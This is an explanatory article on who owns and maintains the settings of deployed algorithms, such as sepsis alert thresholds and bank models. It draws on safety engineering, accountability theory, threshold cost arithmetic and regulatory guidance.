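# Ownership and human control of deployed algorithms in organisations

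## Deployed algorithms, their settings and their owners

Organisations use algorithms to guide many routine decisions, such as which patients a nurse checks first, which payments a bank holds back and how a chatbot answers a customer. Each system depends on settings that people chose and can change. Owning an algorithm within an organisation means having the duty to keep those settings right and the authority to change them or switch the system off. Much of the thinking about this duty comes from safety engineering and the philosophy of accountability, and predates the AI systems people now apply it to.

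### A sepsis alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better when staff catch it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US maker of electronic health records, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Each hospital that uses the model picks a threshold, and the system alerts staff when a patient's risk reaches that score. Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, used a threshold of 6 for its inpatients. Many other institutions used 5 or 6, according to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

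Michigan Medicine chose 6 as the alert threshold for the Epic Sepsis Model. That was within the range Epic had suggested, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, so the hospital and the vendor each had some grounds for holding the other responsible. In 2021 Michigan researchers reported that at this threshold the model missed two-thirds of the patients who had sepsis, while raising alerts on 18% of all patients in hospital. Epic objected in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It argued that a threshold that low would suit a rapid response team screening widely, that attending physicians and nurses would want a higher one, and that "each health system needs to set thresholds" for each type of user.

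It also matters who would notice if the threshold of 6 became wrong, as it arguably did in spring 2020. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) applied a threshold of 6 to scores from before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Over those weeks the number of patients in the 24 hospitals fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, because the hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, but alerts rose by 43%, from 953 a day to 1,363. Nurses at Michigan noticed and told the hospital that the volume of alerts was untenable. The hospital paused the alerts three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission. According to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), the decision fell to a standing committee on clinical AI, whose chair co-wrote the paper.

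The two accounts differ on what had gone wrong. Finlayson and colleagues hold that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, causing the model to raise spurious alerts. Wong and colleagues are more cautious. They did not measure accuracy, and they point out that the patients who remained in hospital were sicker on average, which would raise scores even if the model worked perfectly. This disagreement matters less for the threshold than it seems to, because a ward can respond to only so many alerts. A threshold that suited the staff in February could produce more alerts than they could handle in April, even if every score was accurate.

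Michigan had a committee that could act on what the nurses reported, but it is less clear how many other hospitals have one. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) found that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of those, 79% evaluated or monitored at least some of their models after putting them into use. At another 18%, the person who answered the survey, typically the chief information officer, did not know whether anyone did this.

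### Algorithms, settings and the people around them

A deployed algorithm is a rule-based, statistical or AI system whose outputs an organisation uses in its daily work. Hospitals often test a model by running it "silently" for a while, so that no clinician sees its scores. A model at this stage is not yet deployed.

A setting, or parameter, is a value that people can change to alter what the algorithm does. Settings include thresholds, risk limits, defaults, hand-chosen weights and system prompts (the standing instructions that a company gives a chatbot before customers use it). Machine-learning engineers also use "parameters" to mean learned weights, the values that a model learns from data. This can cause confusion, because someone can decide to change a threshold and do it in a moment, while changing learned weights means training the model again.

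A hospital can have Epic's second sepsis model, released in 2022, refitted to its own past patients, which changes the learned weights. It chooses the threshold separately. Health systems that have refitted the model can still need different thresholds. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied four such systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Epic recommended 25 for a first evaluation and left each health system to settle its own value after local testing. A threshold of 25 would have caught fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan and more than 60% at Emory. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second model, and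 someone at each hospital or its parent organisation has to choose the threshold.

A deployed algorithm involves four roles. Developers build it (Epic, in this case), users act on its outputs (here, the nurses and physicians), and reviewers check it independently. The owner is the named person or unit answerable for the algorithm, or for one of its settings, with authority to change or stop it. In practice, one person may hold more than one role. Karandeep Singh headed Michigan's clinical AI committee and co-wrote the study of the alert surge, which makes him partly an owner and partly a reviewer.

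The owner looks after correct functioning, which means that the system does what the organisation intends under present conditions. A system can run without a software error and still not function correctly. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson (2004) makes a similar distinction for physical plant in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*. An engineer can judge the reliability of a single valve, meaning the probability that it will meet its specification over time and under given conditions, by examining the valve. Whether the valve is safe depends on the rest of the plant, and a component that is safe in one system may be dangerous in another. Her examples include the Ariane 5 rocket, which used its predecessor's inertial reference software unchanged but flew a different trajectory, and was lost on its first flight. Another example is the heart pacemaker. The original safety analysis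 assumed adult patients who would lie still in a doctor's office while the doctor programmed the device, but doctors later began to implant pacemakers in children.

### Legal title, blame and override

Ownership here means responsibility for how an algorithm behaves in use, and has little to do with legal title. Epic holds the rights to the sepsis model, and a hospital doesn't acquire them by setting a threshold, but the hospital still has to answer for how the model behaves on its wards. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, a framework for hospital AI, lets vendors supply documentation and updates but leaves responsibility for local authorisation and oversight with the institution, and calls for a named clinical owner as well as an oversight body. Regulators in some industries have their own definitions of an owner.

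An algorithm's owner does most of their work before an accident, while a setting can still be corrected, and is not simply the person who gets the blame afterwards. Leveson separates two reasons for investigating an accident, to assign blame and to understand what happened well enough to prevent the next one. Investigators who want somebody to blame tend to stop when they find a suitable person. After US fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, the investigation identified 130 different factors. The military court-martialled one air traffic control operator and acquitted him.

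It helps to distinguish responsibility from accountability, though writers use the two words in several ways. Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021) review the literature in *Computer Says No* and report one definition in which responsibility is the obligation to perform a task, and accountability is liability for ensuring that somebody performs it. Staff can delegate responsibility, but accountability mostly stays with whoever the law or the organisation assigned it to. An algorithm's owner is accountable in this sense. For example, a department head who owns an algorithm can ask an analyst to count alerts every week, but must still answer for it if nobody counts them.

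The final power is to override an output. A nurse who judges an alert to be false and moves on overrides the algorithm for one patient, but the threshold stays the same, and the next patient with the same score will set off the same alert. Adensamer and colleagues observe that employees who work with such systems often keep final responsibility for each decision but have no say in whether or how the organisation uses the system. That position is uncomfortable, especially for someone without the training to question the output, and the researchers treat such training as a precondition for holding anyone responsible. Overrides are still useful as evidence, but however many there are, they do not change the setting unless someone reports them. Finlayson and colleagues ask clinicians to note when predictions differ from their own judgement, and ask governance teams to make reporting easy and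 to tell those who report concerns what happened as a result.

### The control loop

Leveson's theory of accidents, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), explains why the channel matters so much. It treats an accident as a failure of control, which happens when the people and machines in charge do not adequately handle component failures, changing conditions or unplanned interactions between parts. The theory covers managers and regulators as well as machinery. The traditional approach treats an accident as a chain of events, each causing the next, and looks for the link that broke.

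From the cybernetics of W. Ross Ashby she takes four conditions for controlling anything. The controller needs a goal, a way to affect the system, a model of how the system behaves, and a way to find out what state it is in. A thermostat meets all four with a target temperature, a switch, a very crude model and a thermometer. An owner of the sepsis threshold would meet them like this:

- The goal is to catch sepsis early without sending more alerts than the staff can answer.
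- The means is the authority to move the threshold or turn the alerts off.
- The model is an understanding of what drives the score, including what a wave of feverish patients with a viral infection will do to it.
- The information is a regular count of alerts, false alarms and missed cases, along with what the nurses report.

The owner sets a threshold based on the goal, compares the results with what the hospital wanted, corrects the threshold and checks the results again. The owner can't complete this loop if any one condition is missing. The Michigan nurses had excellent information in April 2020 but no authority over the threshold. A manager with authority but no understanding of the score might have raised the threshold when it would have been better to switch the alerts off. Without information nobody does anything, since, in Leveson's words, "no control system will perform better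 than its measuring channel".

Delay also matters. Michigan's pause came three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission. Leveson notes that a common way to deal with delays is to give control to people lower in the organisation who get information sooner. This would favour an owner close to the ward over one in a head office.

Leveson argues that software that advises a human controller still controls the process indirectly, and that its errors can lead to accidents. This applies to the sepsis model, even though it only advises the clinician. The human also needs a mental model of the software, in addition to one of the process. In 1995 the pilots of an American Airlines flight approaching Cali, in Colombia, entered "R" for a radio beacon called Rozo, which their chart labelled "R". The flight computer used "R" for a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the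 mountains.

STAMP is a way of organising an investigation, and in 2004 there was little evidence for it. Leveson describes her evaluation as informal. She and her colleagues had applied STAMP to several past accidents and found their analyses more complete than the official reports. She did not show that organisations which close their control loops have fewer accidents.

### Boundary areas and overlap areas

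A control loop can also fail because of how an organisation divides the work. Leveson draws on the French researcher Jacques Leplat, who suggested that accidents are most likely in boundary areas and overlap areas. In a boundary area, two controllers' responsibilities meet and it is unclear who is in charge. In an overlap area, two or more controllers act on the same process.

Leplat describes an iron and steel plant where accidents were frequent at the boundary between the blast furnace and transport departments. A signal that told transport workers the state of the furnace stopped working, and nobody repaired it because each department was waiting for the other to do so. The loss of a Milstar military satellite was similar. The launch vehicle flew with erroneous values on a software load tape, and investigators found that nobody had tested the software with the actual tape because everyone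 assumed someone else was doing it. Leveson also cites a suggestion that such problems increase with the number of management levels between the workers and their nearest common manager.

In Leplat's study of the steel industry, 67% of technical incidents with material damage happened in overlap areas, where groups worked on something together, although these areas made up only a small part of all activity. The figure comes from one industry, and joint work may simply be more dangerous. The case of an Airbus A320 approaching Bangalore shows how overlap can contribute to an accident. One pilot had switched off his flight director, a guidance aid, and assumed that the other would do the same. The other had not, and the aircraft went into a descent mode that neither wanted, which contributed to a crash short of the runway.

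If a setting takes the place of the furnace signal, the boundary area corresponds to an unowned setting, one that affects results but that nobody is charged with reviewing. The overlap area corresponds to a disputed setting, which two or more parties want at different values with no agreed way to decide. The second match is looser, because the Bangalore pilots failed to coordinate rather than disagreeing about the right mode. A single case can also fall under both headings, since overlapping responsibility, like a gap, can leave a job undone. The Black Hawk shootdown is such a case in Leveson's own account. The helicopters flew in an area where procedures were ill-defined, and an aircraft surveillance officer and an air traffic controller had different ideas of who was tracking them.

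### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that as organisations hand consequential work to computers, more harms occur for which nobody is accountable. She named four barriers to accountability: many hands, bugs, the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, restates these barriers for machine learning.

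In the last, "ownership" means property. Nissenbaum observed that software companies were strengthening their property rights while disclaiming liability through licence terms. Cooper and colleagues add that liability differs from accountability, since a liable party compensates the victim and an accountable one steps forward to answer for what happened.

People accept "bugs" as an inevitable feature of software, so nobody has to answer for them. Machine learning makes this excuse sound more respectable. Cooper and colleagues imagine a tumour detector that its engineers have shown to be 94% accurate. When it misses a tumour, the engineers can reply that the system is performing exactly as expected. The computer then becomes a scapegoat too, because the error rate looks like a fact of nature, although Cooper and colleagues argue that it results from people's decisions. The sepsis threshold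 is a clear example of such a decision. Changing it alters how many patients the same model misses and how many false alarms it raises, so whoever set the threshold chose the balance between those errors.

Of the barriers to accountability, naming an owner most directly addresses the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a system, it can be hard to find anyone who made the decision that caused the harm. Nissenbaum found this difficulty at several levels, from companies in which no one person is responsible for all development decisions to software that depends on other software. Machine learning adds the people who choose the data, train the model, pick the version to release and monitor it in use, and they often work at different companies. Naming an owner in advance tells an organisation where to start looking for who is responsible. It can name more than one person, since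 Cooper and colleagues think that many, if not all, of the contributors could in principle count as accountable.

US hospitals also seem to divide accountability for their algorithms. Chang and colleagues found that 74% of those using predictive AI held more than one entity accountable for evaluating it, most often a dedicated committee or department heads. A quarter named four entities, and only 3% named none of those on the survey's list. These answers could reflect a careful division of labour or a problem like the steel plant's broken signal, because the question was about who evaluates the models, and a hospital with four evaluators may still have nobody authorised to change the threshold.

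## What a setting decides and why it needs upkeep

Whoever has authority over an alert threshold decides, in effect, how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed case. The arithmetic is short enough to do by hand, and it helps to separate the part of the decision software can take over from the part it can't.

### The threshold rule

Suppose a patient has probability p of having the condition that an alert is there to catch. If the system raises an alert, the chance of a false alarm is 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of one false alarm. If the system stays silent, the expected cost is p × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of one missed case. Alerting costs no more than silence when (1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN. Solving for p gives the rule:

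Act when p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold depends only on how bad a missed case is relative to a false alarm. If a missed case is as bad as 19 false alarms, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 19), or 5%. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) counts wasted time and the severity of an illness as well as money.

This version assumes that correct decisions involve no harm. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) drop that assumption in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, using the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that a woman has ovarian cancer. They set the harm of a missed cancer at 95 and of an unneeded operation at 5, the percentages of such patients who die or suffer severe complications. A cancer that doctors find and treat still has a harm of 15, because some of those patients do badly anyway. Finding it therefore reduces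 the harm by 80 rather than 95, so the threshold is 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%, compared with 5% under the simple rule.

Both versions need a calibrated score, meaning that about one in ten patients with a score of 10% has the condition. The score from Epic's second sepsis model isn't a probability, so a threshold of 25 does not mean a 25% risk. A hospital has to find out what the threshold means by counting true and false alerts, and the result depends on how it counts. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a threshold of 25 produced six false alerts for every true one when the researchers judged each hospital stay once, and 24 when they judged the score separately every hour. A hospital that considered one missed case as bad as 19 false alarms would find the alerts worth having on the first count but not on the second.

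*Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy*, an appraisal of AI for antimicrobial resistance, accepts a fixed threshold on an uncalibrated score if someone has measured on external data how many cases the threshold catches and how many false alarms it raises. The paper rejects a threshold chosen by assuming that a score of 0.3 means a 30% risk.

### A thousand patients

In a hypothetical hospital, a calibrated model sorts 1,000 patients into three groups. The hospital judges a miss as bad as 19 false alarms, so it gives a false alarm a weight of 1 and a miss a weight of 19.

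| Patients | Risk | Cases | Cost of alerting on all of them | Cost of staying silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 2% | 14 | 686 | 266 |
| 200 | 10% | 20 | 180 | 380 |
| 100 | 40% | 40 | 60 | 760 |

The 5% threshold leads to the option with the lower weighted error in every row, counting each miss as 19 false alarms. It gives 300 alerts, 240 of them false, and 14 misses, for a total weighted error of 240 + (14 × 19) = 506. A 20% threshold reduces the false alarms to 60, which the nurses would probably welcome, but raises the misses to 34 and the total to 706.

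The hospital needs only a rough estimate of its cost ratio here. Any ratio between 9 and 49 would lead to the same 300 alerts, because no patient's risk lies between 2% and 10%. Real scores are less neatly spaced, so the number of alerts is more sensitive to the ratio.

The rule also treats each alert as a separate decision, which doesn't work if the ward can answer only 100 alerts. The hospital then does best by alerting on the 100 patients at highest risk, as the 20% threshold does, and the extra cost of 200 is due to the staff shortage. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, distinguish between separate decisions and decisions constrained by capacity, and recommend different ways of evaluating a model in each case.

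### How an untouched setting goes wrong

Now suppose the hospital starts giving everyone in the middle group a new preventive treatment on admission, and their true risk falls from 10% to 3%. Nobody updates the model, so it still scores them at 10% and the system still alerts on all 200, though only six now have the condition. Alerting on the group produces 194 false alarms. Staying silent would miss six cases, which count as much as 6 × 19 = 114 false alarms, so the setting is now wrong for this group even though nobody has changed it.

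This would be hard to notice on the ward. The system still raises 300 alerts and misses 14 cases. The only difference is that 254 alerts are false instead of 240, which a busy nurse could easily overlook. Comparing the model's predictions with what happened does reveal the fault, because the model predicts 74 cases and the hospital finds 60.

Sculley, Holt and other engineers at Google recommended this comparison as a simple check on live systems in their 2015 paper, *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. They applied the idea of technical debt, the extra maintenance work that programmers create by working quickly, to machine learning. One of their examples was a threshold set by hand, such as the score at which a system marks an email as spam. When the model learns from new data, its scores shift and the old threshold may no longer be valid. In that case the model has changed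 rather than the world, but the result is much the same. They added that updating many thresholds by hand across many models is slow and error-prone.

They also called the wider problem of looking after settings "configuration debt". In a mature system, lines of configuration can far outnumber lines of ordinary code, and any line of configuration can contain a mistake. A team might have to remember, for instance, that one input was logged wrongly for three days in September and that another does not exist before October. In their experience, researchers and engineers treated configuration as an afterthought and might not see testing it as important. They wanted systems in which people could easily see how two configurations differ, find settings that no longer do anything, and send every change through code review. Their advice came from experience, and they did not measure how often bad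 settings had caused harm.

More recent cases of drift come from hospitals. The Mayo Clinic had an alert that warned staff when a patient's isolation precautions did not match a recorded infection. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, found that overrides of this alert rose sharply in April 2023. Technical staff looked for a logical error or a change to the live system and found neither. But Mayo had changed its policy around that time and no longer required masks everywhere. This change may not be the whole explanation, because staff described several causes. One may have been an older decision to show nurses and doctors an alert originally meant for infection-control administrators.

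Drift can also be too small to matter. In *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026), a cardiovascular risk model came to over-predict over time, in line with a fall in the disease in UK primary care, but the error was not large. In the example above, if the new treatment had cut the middle group's risk to 6% instead of 3%, alerting on them would still have been the better option. Upkeep is therefore largely checking, and many checks will lead to no change in the setting.

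### The argument for an owner

The case for giving a setting an owner can be put as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Settings express what the organisation wants.
2. Nobody can read the costs of errors off the data alone.
3. Conditions change after the organisation has chosen a setting.
4. So somebody has to keep deciding what the setting should be.

Meta's moderation systems show how a setting expresses an aim. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company was removing millions of pieces of content a day in December 2024, and one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes. To allow more speech, Meta raised the thresholds at which its automated systems remove content and made other changes. It estimated that mistakes in the United States fell by half by the end of March 2025. Over the same period, violent and graphic content on Facebook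 rose from 0.06–0.07% of what people viewed to about 0.09%, which Meta put down partly to people sharing more of it and partly to the effort to reduce mistakes. People who disagree about whether this was a good trade would be disagreeing about what Facebook is for.

The premise applies only to settings that trade one kind of error against another, or one person's interests against another's. Sculley and colleagues also mention a setting that gives a training job enough extra memory to hold a large table, which an engineer can get right without knowing anything about the organisation's aims.

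Choosing a threshold from data alone looks objective, but it still involves a judgement about how bad each kind of error is. The usual way is to pick the threshold that gets the most cases right. As Wynants and colleagues explain, this amounts to assuming that an unneeded operation is as bad as a missed cancer. For ADNEX that threshold is 31%, where the model catches 88% of cancers and correctly clears 85% of healthy patients. At the 6% threshold, which takes the harm of each kind of error into account, it catches 98% of cancers but raises more false alarms, correctly clearing only 61% of healthy patients.

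Of the thousand patients, the 5% threshold gets 254 wrong and the 20% threshold gets 94 wrong, while switching the alerts off gets only the 74 real cases wrong. Someone who wanted the highest accuracy would therefore switch the alerts off, even though the missed cases, weighted at 19 each, would total 74 × 19 = 1,406. Flores and colleagues had an AI model sort 2,610 papers from three conferences held in 2024, and accuracy was the most common measure at two of the conferences.

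In some trades, the costs of a wrong decision are mostly recorded in the accounts. In Elkan's example, a bank must approve or refuse card payments. It loses the full amount if it approves a fraudulent payment and earns 2% if it approves a genuine one, and it can look up both figures. On Elkan's figures, the bank should refuse a 1,000-dollar payment if the chance of fraud is above about 4%, but a 100-dollar payment only if the chance is above about 15%. However, Elkan also includes a 20-dollar loss for annoying an honest customer and a 20-dollar gain for stopping a thief. Somebody has to estimate those amounts, and a bank that was losing customers might well want to change the figure for annoying them.

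Modern tools still need people to supply such figures. The documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, shows how to find the best threshold automatically. In its credit application example, the user must first state that accepting a bad customer costs five times as much as turning away a good one.

Wynants and colleagues suggest asking clinicians how many unneeded operations they would accept to find one cancer. An answer of 16 gives a threshold of 1/17, or about 6%. But doctors and patients tend to value outcomes differently, and where waiting lists are long, a false alarm also delays care for someone who needs it. Two hospitals, or two departments of one hospital, can therefore reasonably choose different thresholds for the same model.

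### What automatic recalibration can fix

A sceptic could accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion, arguing that an organisation should choose its cost ratio once and let software keep the probabilities accurate. An owner would then have nothing to do. Sculley and colleagues leaned towards this view in 2015. They suggested learning thresholds from held-out data and thought automated responses were often well worth building because people can respond too slowly.

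The sceptic is right about the drift in the example. Recalibration would compare the middle group's scores with its recent outcomes and lower the scores from 10% to 3%. The threshold could stay at 5%, the alerts on that group would stop, and the total cost would fall from 520 to 440. Raising the threshold above 10% by hand would have the same effect. Flores and colleagues cite a general result that choosing the best threshold for a miscalibrated model is equivalent to recalibrating it.

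The method also works on real data, but only partly. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, trained a model on loans issued before 2010 and tested it on loans from each year from 2010 to 2018, about 1.35 million loans in all. Recalibrating every year cut the average gap between predicted and actual default rates from 3.5 to 2.6 percentage points. It did not make the model better at ranking borrowers, as the chance that a defaulter scored worse than a non-defaulter stayed at 61%. Retraining the model every year raised that chance to 66%. Yearly recalibration also made performance vary more from year to year than leaving the model alone, perhaps because each new fit overreacted to a single year's data, although nine years is a short series.

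Recalibration doesn't measure how much harm errors do. Suppose the hospital loses a third of its nurses, so that each false alarm takes time from patients who need it more. The patients' risks haven't changed and the scores are still accurate, but the threshold should probably go up. *An explainable streaming early identification model for early neurological deterioration* proposes re-estimating an alert threshold at intervals from recent local cases, while monitoring the rates of false alarms and missed cases. This method has not yet been tested in live use. Even if it works, someone has to choose the target balance between the two rates.

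In 2026, a new US heart guideline replaced an old risk calculator with a more accurate one called PREVENT (Khan and Eaton, *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*). PREVENT's estimates are about 40–50% lower than the old ones, according to Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)* (2026), so keeping the old thresholds would have cut the number of people who qualified for cholesterol-lowering statins. The guideline's writers had to choose new thresholds. They recommended treatment from a ten-year risk of 5% and called it reasonable from 3%, partly because trials had found a net benefit at that level.

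The 2026 dyslipidemia guideline also made statins reasonable for some adults under 60 whose ten-year risk is low but whose 30-year risk is 10% or more. The American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) reports that nearly 25 million more US adults are now eligible than under the previous guideline, with the largest increase among middle-aged people in this group. They became eligible because the guideline writers decided that harm 30 years away should count, and no recalibration of a ten-year risk score would have added them.

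Recalibration can also make a working system worse, because it relies on recorded outcomes, which include the effects of treatment. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) found that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had about 20% lower odds of death. Asthma does not protect people from pneumonia. The likely explanation is that patients with asthma got more urgent care, so a model that learns from these records will underestimate how much danger they are in without that care.

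The same problem could affect the middle group. Suppose there is no new treatment on admission, and their recorded risk drops from 10% to 3% because nurses respond to the alerts and prevent most of the cases. The data look the same as if a new treatment had lowered the risk, so the software lowers the scores and the alerts stop. This time all 20 cases return, and the cost rises from 180 to 380. The scores would eventually rise again, but only after enough patients had been harmed.

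A person who knows the ward could tell the two situations apart by asking why the risk had fallen. There are also statistical remedies. For models that influence their own training data, Sculley and colleagues suggest adding some randomness or keeping part of the data free of the model's influence. In a hospital, that could mean withholding alerts for a few randomly chosen patients, and software probably wouldn't be allowed to make that decision by itself.

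Automatic monitoring also has settings. Testing a well-calibrated model's calibration every day at the usual 5% significance level should produce about 18 false warnings a year. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) offers a monitor that limits the chance of ever raising a false warning, but its user has to choose the limit. Rahman and Tabassum built a controller that retrains or recalibrates only when the data have shifted far enough. It did fairly well, with one retraining and two recalibrations in nine years. But it has four trigger levels, and they chose the two for drift using all nine years of data, which a lender would not have in advance. They also assumed that retraining costs five times as much as recalibrating.

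The sceptic's case for having people make fewer decisions is therefore stronger than the case for having them make none. If software keeps the scores accurate, an owner can spend less time on the threshold and more on checking whether the cost ratio is still right and whether the outcomes are safe to learn from. Planning values in a stock system need the same kind of attention.

Several people can share this work. *Scaling Wireless Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Across an 8-Hospital Health System* describes a hospital group that gave patients wearable sensors and had a central team screen the alerts. The team dismissed about half of them. After the launch, the leaders of the group's virtual medicine service reviewed the alert thresholds with frontline nurses, who know the burden of false alarms better than most.

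## How organisations assign ownership

Several people can maintain a threshold together, as they did at that hospital group, but someone still has to answer for the value they choose. Bank supervisors have described this role since at least 2011, and the differences in their wording matter. They write about "models", meaning methods that use statistics, economics or similar theory to turn data into estimates, and most call this person the model owner.

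### How bank supervisors define an owner

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, issued *SS1/23* (2023). It took effect in May 2024 for firms with permission to calculate their capital requirements using their own models. The Canadian equivalent, *Guideline E-23* (2025) from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), covers banks and insurers and takes effect on 1 May 2027.

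In the United States, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same guidance on model risk management in 2011. The Federal Reserve issued it as a letter, SR 11-7, and the OCC as a bulletin (OCC, 2011). On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2.

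| Guidance | Who the owner is | What the owner answers for |
|---|---|---|
| OCC, 2011 | Left to the bank | "ultimate accountability for model use and performance" |
| PRA, in force 2024 | An individual | Development, implementation and use, and keeping performance within expectation |
| OSFI, in force 2027 | One or more units or individuals | Coordinating development, deployment and monitoring, and keeping the records |
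| Federal Reserve, 2026 | No such role | Banks identify the individuals responsible for "key activities" instead |

The British and Canadian definitions give owners different jobs, though they look similar. If a British bank's model performs badly, the model's owner has to answer for that. A Canadian owner could coordinate the work properly and still point out that someone else approved the model, because OSFI gives approval to a separate person or committee. OSFI also accepts a unit as the owner. A unit is still there when an employee leaves, but the problem of many hands can reappear inside it if nobody takes the job personally. A Canadian bank is free to be stricter, and OSFI expects it to define the accountability of owners, reviewers and users explicitly.

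The PRA presents its definition as the usual one and leaves each firm to arrange the roles, but firms should document an owner for every model under its *Model risk management principles for banks*, the detailed part of SS1/23. The owner makes sure that someone monitors the model's performance against board-approved limits, that the model goes through the right validation, and that its record is accurate. One senior manager is accountable for the bank's whole system of managing models, but individual owners remain responsible for their models. These points come from the May 2024 version of SS1/23, which the PRA has since updated.

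SR 26-2 calls for clear roles "with well-defined accountability" but never mentions a model owner. *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026), a comparison of the two US texts by the consultancy Patomak, lists the term among the deletions, along with the expectation of an annual review. A bank could now follow the guidance by naming a developer, a validator and someone to monitor performance, without making anyone accountable for whether it should still be using the model. Banks that already have model owners can keep them. The guidance is not enforceable, and a bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor model management.

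Britain, by contrast, added a requirement in the same week. According to the PRA's *LIAF01/26* (2026), a notice of minor amendments, firms with approved internal models must from 16 April 2026 also assess their management of stress-test models against SS1/23. The PRA says this is partly to reinforce clear accountability.

None of these definitions gives the owner the power to switch a model off. Under the 2011 US guidance, risk-control staff should have authority to restrict a model's use. The PRA describes a similar power for a central model risk function, and in Canada the approver decides whether a model can go into use and stay in use. This makes sense because the person who wants a model shouldn't be the only one able to stop it. But if a bank copies one of these definitions into its policy without specifying what the owner may change, the owner could have a goal and information but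 no means of acting on them.

The rules also don't cover some deployed algorithms. SR 26-2 excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. A rule that holds every payment above a fixed amount could fall outside the guidance, even though someone has to choose the amount. The PRA asks firms to consider applying its principles to complex rule-based methods that materially affect decisions, and expects documented controls for simpler ones.

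### The hourglass model

Researchers at the University of Turku in Finland designed a scheme for AI systems in any industry, in which the owner does have explicit authority. Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues (2022), in *Putting AI Ethics into Practice*, call it the hourglass model. Laws, ethical principles and pressure from stakeholders enter at the top, the organisation turns them into its own strategy and values in the narrow middle, and people apply these to individual AI systems at the bottom. The bottom layer consists of 67 tasks, three of which create the roles that answer for most of the others:

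- A head of AI oversees the development and operation of all the organisation's AI systems.
- An AI system owner oversees decisions about one system, from development to retirement.
- An algorithm owner does the same for one algorithm inside a system, working with the system owner and the head of AI.

Each owner should know enough to make "informed risk-reward decisions" and have adequate authority and resources. Knowledge and authority match two of Leveson's conditions for control. Resources are a useful addition because an owner with no analyst and no time won't find out whether a threshold has gone wrong.

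Having separate owners for the system and the algorithm can be useful because one algorithm can serve several systems. Suppose a hospital uses the same sepsis score for alerts to ward nurses and for a list that a rapid response team checks every hour. The algorithm owner would look after the score, including its accuracy, its biases and any new version from the vendor. Epic argued that nurses and a rapid response team need different thresholds, so the owner of each system would choose that system's threshold.

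The division also creates the kind of boundary where Leplat found accidents. Mäntymäki and colleagues make the algorithm owner responsible for ensuring that data quality is checked, while the system owner must start the correction if a check finds a problem. This works only if the two owners talk to each other. A small organisation could avoid the risk by giving both jobs to one person.

*Organisational roles and functions for explaining AI*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, describes a simpler arrangement in which a single product manager sets the requirements for an AI system and stays responsible for maintaining and improving it throughout its life. The document has a narrower purpose, which is to make sure that people affected by a decision can get an explanation of it. It is under review after a change in the law.

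Mäntymäki and colleagues developed the hourglass model with companies and tested it at a large Finnish financial firm. They did not measure whether AI systems worked better afterwards, and they call for case studies of how organisations govern AI in practice.

### Records of ownership

A nurse or an analyst with a question about a threshold needs to know which person to call, and a policy document that names only a role is little help. The organisation needs an inventory that lists a named owner and a next review date for each algorithm, and a rule for what happens when an owner leaves.

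OSFI is the most specific about the first three. It says an institution should record every model's identifier, description, risk rating, owner and developer, and whether the model was developed in-house or came from a vendor. If the risk is more than negligible, the institution should record another 11 items, including the reviewer, the approver, the approved uses and the next review date. A model rated as negligible risk can therefore have an owner but no recorded review date, which makes the risk rating important. OSFI wants institutions to review the ratings regularly and to survey their departments periodically for unreported models.

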